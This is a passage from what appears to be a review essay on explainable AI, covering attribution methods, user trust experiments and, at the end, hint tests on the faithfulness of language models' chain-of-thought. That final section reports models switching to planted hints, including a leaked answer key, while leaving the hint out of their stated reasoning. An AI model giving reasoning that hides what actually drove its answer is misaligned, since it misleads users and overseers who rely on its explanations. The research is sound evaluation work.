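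Practitioners had no good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants. In 68% of answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Among those who saw a conflict, SHAP was the clear favourite, chosen 67% of the time it appeared. Participants usually chose a method because it had better theory or was newer, because its result matched their intuition, or because it suited tabular data. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether the model does something unexpected.

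Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 respondents who had encountered such conflicts, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them at work. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because these people use the tools professionally. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose, and outsiders are less likely to notice when developers can choose freely among conflicting methods.

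*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the developer deciding how much agreement to require. This could help if the training makes the model simpler. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not replace testing the explanations against the model's behaviour.

### Why an attribution may not answer "what if?"

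People often read attributions as advice. If debt has a large share in the refusal, it seems to follow that less debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of models this conclusion can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

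- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for some comparison data.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would have got alone.

A model with one input shows the source of the problem. Suppose the bank's model uses only debt, the average risk is 0.50 and the applicant's is 0.90. Completeness requires debt's share to be the full difference, 0.40, because there is no other input. That share depends only on her risk and the average, so it would be the same whether a little more debt raised her risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. She therefore can't use it to decide whether to increase or reduce her debt. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

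The theorem assumes that the input can vary smoothly around the applicant's value, as debt can, and that the comparison data includes some values outside the small range she is asking about. Its most important assumption is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near her case and in a different, fairly simple way further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the common methods give the right answer for them.

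Under these assumptions, any share can occur with any behaviour near the case. Debt can therefore have the same share in two models even though repaying it would help her under one and hurt her under the other. Someone who sees only the shares cannot tell the two models apart. A user's *sensitivity* and *specificity* are the rates at which they correctly recognise each kind of model, taking the worst case for each. The sum of these rates cannot exceed 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

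The theorem covers worst cases, and training on real data might produce models for which attributions do work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and asked whether an attribution could be used to predict if the output would rise or fall with an input, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because the networks there were simple, but no method beat guessing on images. The theorem is therefore a fair warning about practice, though the experiments used small networks and only two kinds of question.

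They also proposed a remedy, which is to test the model directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, a developer can change that input many times and watch the output. They calculated that, for a model with ten inputs and a known limit on how fast its output can change, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of cases of real sensitivity with no false alarms. An auditor inside a bank could do this easily, but giving outsiders that many runs would raise questions about privacy and secrecy.

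### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual explanations also query the model directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes them as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them and get a better result in future. A typical search runs the model on many altered versions of a person's file. Among the versions that get the output the person wants, such as a granted loan, it reports the one closest to the real file.

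A counterfactual explanation is easy to verify. If the bank says that 3,000 euros less debt would have been enough for approval, anyone with access to the model can change that figure and run the application again. In this narrow sense the explanation is faithful by construction, and it is short enough for a customer to understand.

But many such statements can be true at once. The same applicant might also have got the loan with 250 euros more income a month, or with a different postcode. Each changes one input, so a search for the fewest changes would not favour any of them. A bank that reported only the debt would be telling the truth but leaving out the postcode, the fact she most needed to contest the refusal. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) note in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that searches often aim for the fewest changes, and that the results often fail to give people advice they can or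 will act on. The statement about the debt also applies only to the model the bank used that day, and may no longer hold if the bank retrains the model before she has paid off the debt.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a model can also change its attributions, even when the data is the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied inputs that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. When developers train a model twice from different random starting points, one version may rely on income and the other on the ratio, with equal accuracy.

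From this they proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every input above or below every other, which is unrelated to shares adding up. A stable ranking is the same for both versions of the model, but the versions rank the two inputs in opposite orders, so the ranking is wrong about one version. A ranking that is right about both versions has to change with each retraining, so it isn't stable. The only other option is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete. Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, verified the result.

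The size of the effect depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting is a widely used method that builds many small decision trees in sequence. In an idealised version of it, the input that happens to come first can receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of an equally informative input, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.8, that is nearly three times as much. Of the 77 public data sets examined, 68% produced unstable rankings.

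Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 versions of the model and averaging their SHAP values, which makes the order of inputs flip less than 1% of the time and shows equivalent inputs as tied. This is an improvement for a scientist who wants to know what the data support. It helps the loan applicant less, because her refusal came from one particular model, and the average describes what such models tend to use, which may differ from what that one used.

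### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Because of such problems, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further and argued in a 2019 paper that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, she reasoned, it would be a readable version of the model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its readers can't tell where. She also thought that complicated models are not usually worth the trouble, because a well-made interpretable model is often about as accurate for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit histories and criminal records.

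Critics reply that accuracy may suffer. Lundberg and Lee began from the premise that complicated models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets, and that this creates a tension with interpretability. Krishna and colleagues say much the same of neural networks, but their own test results give Rudin some support. They trained four types of model on each of two tables of data:

| Type of model | Accuracy on defendants' risk scores | Accuracy on credit risk |
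|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much as a scoring table does, and here it did as well as the neural network or better. These are only two small data sets, and the credit test had 200 applicants, so a gap of a few points means little. The critics have a stronger case with photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the kind of decision most central to ethics principles, such as loans and bail.

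An interpretable model solves only part of the problem, because its explanations can change when it is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found the greatest instability in Lasso, a standard method for building short linear models, because it may give all the weight to one of two equivalent inputs and none to the other. A bank using such a model could tell an applicant that her income decided the case, then cite her debt ratio after retraining. Both explanations would describe the model accurately at the time, but the reason given would depend partly on chance in training.

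Defenders of post-hoc methods also point out that these methods help developers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model, and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 named snow. This fall in trust was a success by UNESCO's standard of "good reason to trust". But the fault was deliberate and very visible, and the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations.

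Another of their experiments bears on Ferrario and Loi's view that test results, not explanations, are the reason to trust a model. A model for sorting posts about atheism and Christianity scored 94% on its test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". A second version, trained without many of these accidental clues, scored 89% on the same test. On newly collected web pages, the second version was right 69% of the time and the original 57%. Members of the public who compared LIME explanations of the two were good at picking the better one, whereas choosing by test score would have meant picking the worse one. Explanations can therefore show that a test is flawed, although confirming the flaw in this case required the new web pages.

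More recent evidence is less encouraging. Kenny and colleagues describe a study by Bhattacharya and others in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. Those who saw SHAP values and simplified rules improved it least, those who saw information about the data's quality did better, and those who saw both kinds of information did best. Attributions seem more useful alongside other information than on their own.

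A further reply to Rudin is that some newer methods come with guarantees, though each guarantee is narrow. Bilodeau's repeated queries reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided that the output cannot change too fast as the input changes. Averaging over many models makes a ranking stable. Sundararajan and Najmi offer a version of the Shapley value that never credits an input the model ignores, but someone still has to choose the reference person. An applicant is likely to ask why the bank refused her, and none of these guarantees covers that general question.

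### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning the attempt to win users' trust through post-hoc explanations. Their position paper, by nearly 50 authors from universities and companies, covers complicated systems such as deep neural networks, including language models that explain their own answers. They trace the failures of explainable AI to two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. They want experts in each field to test and certify what AI systems produce instead, while specialists continue to study how the models work inside.

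The critique centres on the "deep-superficial paradox". Explanations that capture a neural network's real workings are too complicated for its users, while simpler ones leave out or distort those workings. The field therefore can't offer explanations that are both true and useful. LIME's trade-off between matching the model closely and keeping its list of words short is an example.

The paradox rules out less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "You would have got the loan with 3,000 euros less debt" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it is true, checkable and easy to understand. The paradox also depends partly on the paper's definitions. The glossary states that if an explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so any explanation that still counts as post-hoc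 must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Under these definitions, no experiment could show that a post-hoc explanation is faithful.

The paper also says explanations should meet the standards of science and identify causes that hold in the real world. That is reasonable for a researcher looking for the genes behind a disease, but a loan applicant wants to know what the model did with her file. If it used her postcode, then "your postcode raised your score" is a correct explanation, whether or not living there causes anyone to default. The paper criticizes some methods for highlighting inputs that have no statistical connection with the outcome but that the model needs to predict well. Such an explanation may confuse people, but it describes the model accurately.

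Afroogh and colleagues are more convincing about the field's record. They cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which offered little to help people make sense of the AI. They also observe that developers have benefited more from these tools than the users they were meant for. Their criticism is narrower than their paper's title suggests, because they exclude interpretable models and accept that explanation tools help with debugging.

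Their main alternative is certification by experts, and they write that a system that is always right needs no explanation in practice. Certification resembles the drug trials that other defenders of opaque systems invoke, and it has the same limits. Even if experts certified that the model was always right, the applicant would not know whether her postcode had decided her case. The bank could find out by changing the postcode in her file and running the model again.

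## Controlled experiments on trust and reliance

An accurate explanation protects a loan applicant only if it helps the person reading it make better decisions. To test this, researchers show members of the public a model's predictions, some with explanations and some without, and ask them to make their own decisions. In early studies, people who saw explained predictions often made more accurate decisions than people who worked without the model.

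Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a problem with these results. In nearly all the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people were with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people shown the AI's advice with an explanation 75%. As with the hypothetical loan officer, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even an uninformative explanation.

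### Matching the AI to the people it advises

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, chose a task at which people and the AI were closer in ability. Their participants, online workers hired for small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. Each time they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and kept their answer or switched to the AI's. Working alone, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time.

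In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, those who saw the score switched to the AI's answer more often than those who didn't. Without scores, people switched about equally often whether the AI was nearly certain or close to guessing. The scores therefore helped people calibrate their trust case by case, but final decisions were no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so someone who rightly doubted a prediction usually had no better answer.

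In the second experiment, a bar chart of Shapley values replaced the score. The researchers expected that when the model was unsure, no bar would stand out and people would be more careful. Instead, people switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, much like those who saw only the prediction. But each group had only nine people. Samples this small can easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that explanations fail.

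Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,626 people for three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the others also saw explanations. About 100 people in each group finished. The explanations for the reviews were either LIME highlights of influential words or passages that a researcher had picked by hand. Those for the logic questions were short arguments based on a test preparation book.

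AI advice helped in all three tasks. With beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference, and hand-picked passages did no better than those picked by LIME. With the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

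The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only confidence scores. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to recognise, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less. Explanations may therefore be less persuasive when people can see the error themselves.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but, as in the income experiment, their overall accuracy didn't improve.

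Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw this changing display with hand-picked passages found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, although the first group was no more accurate. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people with AI advice were slightly more confident than people without it, but found no sign that explanations raised their confidence further.

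### Readable models and error detection

LIME only approximates a model, so people might reasonably ignore what it highlights. An interpretable model doesn't have this weakness. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether people make better use of such models. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. All versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how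 the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they evidently understood it. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-fact version without seeing its formula, even though following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so the readable model would have seemed successful if the experiment had relied only on a questionnaire.

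The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the weight for bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

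In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all the apartments before they knew that a model would be involved. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the simple readable model no more weight than the complicated hidden one. But this time, people who saw the formula were as good as the others at correcting the model's errors.

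Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that pricing the apartments first had made people notice the strange layout, which they might otherwise have missed while studying the formula. They tested this with 800 more participants, half of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who saw no warning, those shown the formula again corrected the model less than those who weren't, but there was no significant difference among participants who saw the warning.

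A completely faithful explanation can therefore distract people from the case in front of them. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because the researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's formula to see where it would go wrong. Experts with time to study the formula could find the fault, but the formula didn't help people who had to price one apartment after another.

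### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a different reason why explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people may do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer without checking. According to this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

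Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each correct answer and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Someone who finds and corrects every error earns an average of 10 cents more per question than someone who copies the AI. If checking each answer takes five minutes, many people will reasonably decide that the extra 10 cents isn't worth it. An explanation that cuts the check to ten seconds could change their minds.

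The researchers tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the path.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not clearly reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and made more correct decisions. People who received written directions such as "left, up, right" overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who received no explanation.

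The written directions didn't increase overreliance. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that explanations generally make people trust an AI more, whatever they contain. However, the directions contained the full route, so the experiment tested an explanation that was hard to use rather than one that was empty.

When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they overrelied less when the reward was higher. In the last experiment, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to read or that came with harder mazes.

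These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test. A highlighted path comes close to proving its answer, and the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A feature attribution proves much less, since a loan officer who reads that missed payments added 0.20 to an applicant's risk still can't tell whether the applicant will repay.

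In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) develop this into a general theory. They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's prediction, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation method. They also distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. An officer who follows a model that usually outperforms him may have a sound strategy even when the model is wrong. Judging him by his strategy may be fairest, since he can't know the outcome when he decides, but the applicant is still affected by the outcome.

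Their theory concerns correct decisions, so it leaves out explanations that reveal an unfair reason, such as the applicant's postcode, without verifying the prediction.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to reason for themselves, for example by making them wait before the AI's explanation appears. The task was about the nutritional content of meals in photographs. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its right advice. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

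An organisation that chooses its software by asking staff which version they trust could therefore reject the version that works best. The loss of good advice also matters. If an officer has two options and a forced delay makes him reject five more wrong recommendations and five more right ones, his accuracy stays the same.

The apartment experiments suggest that thinking first can help without such a loss. When people priced the apartments before seeing the model, access to its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its errors, and they gave its advice similar weight with or without the formula. But that experiment had no group that saw the model first, so it can't show how much difference the order made.

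### Loans, cars and skin lesions: recent tests

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, studied decisions closer to those that ethics principles usually address. They reanalysed data from 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who judged job applications. All of them saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and either a local explanation, which was a feature attribution for that applicant, or a model-centric one, which gave rules or summaries of the model's behaviour.

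When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people would decide correctly, and local explanations raised the odds by a further 46%. The estimates imply that explanations increased the probability of a correct decision from about 73% to 81% when the AI was confident, and from 49% to 59% when it wasn't. But because the AI was right in these cases, deciding correctly meant agreeing with it, so the increase could reflect persuasion as much as understanding.

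When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of explanations depended on people's "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano report that local explanations reduced copying of the AI's answer from about 28% to 11% among people with low scores but raised it from 17% to 24% among people with high scores. They suggest that people who enjoy thinking may find reasons to justify the answer.

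This finding is tentative because it rests on only 133 decisions. The paper's coefficients also imply far more copying than its percentages do. For low scorers in the hiring task, for example, the coefficients imply rates of 81% and 62%. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but its size is unclear. Since every participant saw some kind of explanation, the study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

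*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All received AI advice, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was wrong half the time. On average, each person switched from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times and from a right answer to wrong advice about once.

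Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived transparency related to harmful switches, in which people changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
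| Through seeing the AI as responsible | +0.22 |
| **Total** | **+0.17** |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. If these links are causal, an explanation could both help people notice errors and make them less careful.

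The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. The rest of the analysis relies on ratings given after the task, when people who had followed the AI might have rated it competent to justify their choice. In the randomised comparison, explanations made the AI seem more transparent but correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105) and trust (0.097). In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

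*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about a model's limitations helps them calibrate their trust. In the preregistered study, a representative sample of 418 members of the British public each evaluated AI predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled the training data, and a saliency map.

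Only the introduction differed between the five groups:

- One group saw no examples of predictions.
- One saw examples in which the AI was confident.
- One saw examples in which it was unconfident.
- One saw an example of each.
- The last saw an example of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Ventura and colleagues then compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. Examples alone made little difference. People who learned about the AI's limitations differed significantly in calibration from people who saw no examples, but only on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the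 analysis accounted for people's earlier attitudes and experience. The researchers had predicted that showing limitations would calibrate trust best, and they concluded that the results partly confirmed this.

The set of images a person saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Part of this difference arises because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so a person who rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The set of images accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

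The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants also hardly made the distinction that philosophers may insist on between trust, which is an attitude, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.93, so questionnaires may not be able to measure them separately.

Every participant saw a saliency map, so the study doesn't show whether the map helped. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the results concern their judgements about the AI, not their reliance on it.

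### Explanations that adapt to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. Lay people answered school science questions, and practising doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

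The AI was a simulation that chose the right answer with a set probability. One version was right 71% of the time and gave accurate confidence scores. The other, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. In all settings, people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's next answer, whether it was right or wrong.

When trust fell below 5, the adaptive system added a supporting explanation with reasons to accept its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added a counter-explanation with reasons the answer might be wrong. The researchers compared each approach with a group that received only answers and confidence scores, in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

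| User's trust | What the system added | Effect on reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Supporting explanation | 13–31% less underreliance | 10–19% |
| High | Counter-explanation | 10–23% less overreliance | 8–20% |

Using both in the same session combined their benefits. Always showing supporting explanations was less effective and lowered the doctors' accuracy. The timing of an explanation may therefore matter as much as its content, which could help explain why experiments that show the same kind of explanation in every case often find little benefit.

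Some of the improvement may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced overreliance without any explanation. Changes in trust during the session, perhaps caused partly by the explanations, also weaken the comparison, because people who reached a given level of trust in one group may have differed from those who reached it in another.

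Another practical obstacle is that the system needs a measure of the user's trust, and few people would rate their trust after every decision at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

The simulated AI in this study chose its answers by weighted chance, so it had no reasoning for the explanations to describe faithfully. The explanations were arguments for and against each possible answer, written by a language model, and they still helped people decide. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful but made people worse at correcting errors.

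### What short online tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted between about 13 and 35 minutes and paid participants a few dollars. The maze experiment showed that even a 50-cent reward can reduce overreliance, so overreliance rates measured with small rewards may not apply to a bank or a court. A loan officer might check the AI's advice more carefully if he could lose his job over a bad loan, or less carefully if he were short of time.

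Participants also saw errors far more often than many professionals would. In most experiments, the AI was wrong in between one-sixth and one-half of cases. In the car experiment, the researchers had to alter a model's inputs because it made too few mistakes. If a bank's system were wrong once in 50 cases, an officer might go days without seeing an error. A half-hour experiment cannot show whether the officer would still read the explanations after a year.

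Another difference is that participants in the income, review and science-question experiments learned after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to discover when the AI was unreliable. Loan officers don't get feedback that quickly, and they get none about the applicants they refuse.

Bansal and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions. An experienced officer might recognise that a model has misread an unusual source of income, while a member of the public would see only a plausible chart. Experts may miss such errors too, but an experiment on lay people can't show whether they do.

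Participants in these experiments judged other people's incomes, loan applications or skin images, and the AI decided nothing about the participants themselves. Their trust mostly reflected how often they thought the AI was right. Unlike a refused applicant, they had no personal reason to ask whether it was fair.

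## Language models' explanations of their own answers

In most of the experiments so far, the explanations came from a separate procedure such as LIME or from the researchers. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write its own explanations. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it can reply in fluent prose rather than bar charts. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also write a long chain of thought before they answer.

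LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, so their results depend on how the model behaves, even when they describe that behavior badly. A language model's explanation need not depend on the calculation behind its answer in any comparable way. The model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, by plausibly continuing the text so far.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had a model answer a question and then prompted it again to explain the answer. Some prompts also told it to mention that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. One question was about a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When the prompt called for certainty, it explained that carts stuck together move at the same velocity.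 When the prompt called for doubt, it made up a reason to be unsure, writing that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

A chain of thought is more likely to be the model's real reasoning than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes it first and uses it as input when producing the answer. But the prompt is also input, and something in it can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

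### The hint test

Researchers usually check for such omissions by planting an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a typical version:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researchers keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
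4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

If a model switches its answer 100 times and acknowledges the hint in 40 of those cases, its acknowledgment rate is 40%. In the other 60, the reader sees an argument for the new answer that leaves out the hint that apparently caused the switch.

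Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, according to Young. They biased models, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' answers shifted but their explanations never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

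Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint and switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

These rates look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1, which both tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference from Anthropic's result. His results also varied greatly with the method of judging. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords first, so any mention of a professor's opinion could count as an acknowledgement,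 and sent only unclear cases to three other language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, keyword search first |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
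| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results in the row for expert opinion depend heavily on the definition. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases Claude did not find that their reasoning relied on the professor's view. A chain of thought can name an influence and then argue for the answer on other grounds.

Young also found that models acknowledged the hint far more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer, about 87.5% of the time versus 28.6% by a rough keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to select an option, so they had little reason to mention the hint again. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

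The test has other weaknesses. A model may switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to report. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. A high score could still mislead, because a model that reports a conspicuous planted hint may omit subtler influences. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

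Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a result from one kind of question may not hold for another.

### Influences from emails and files

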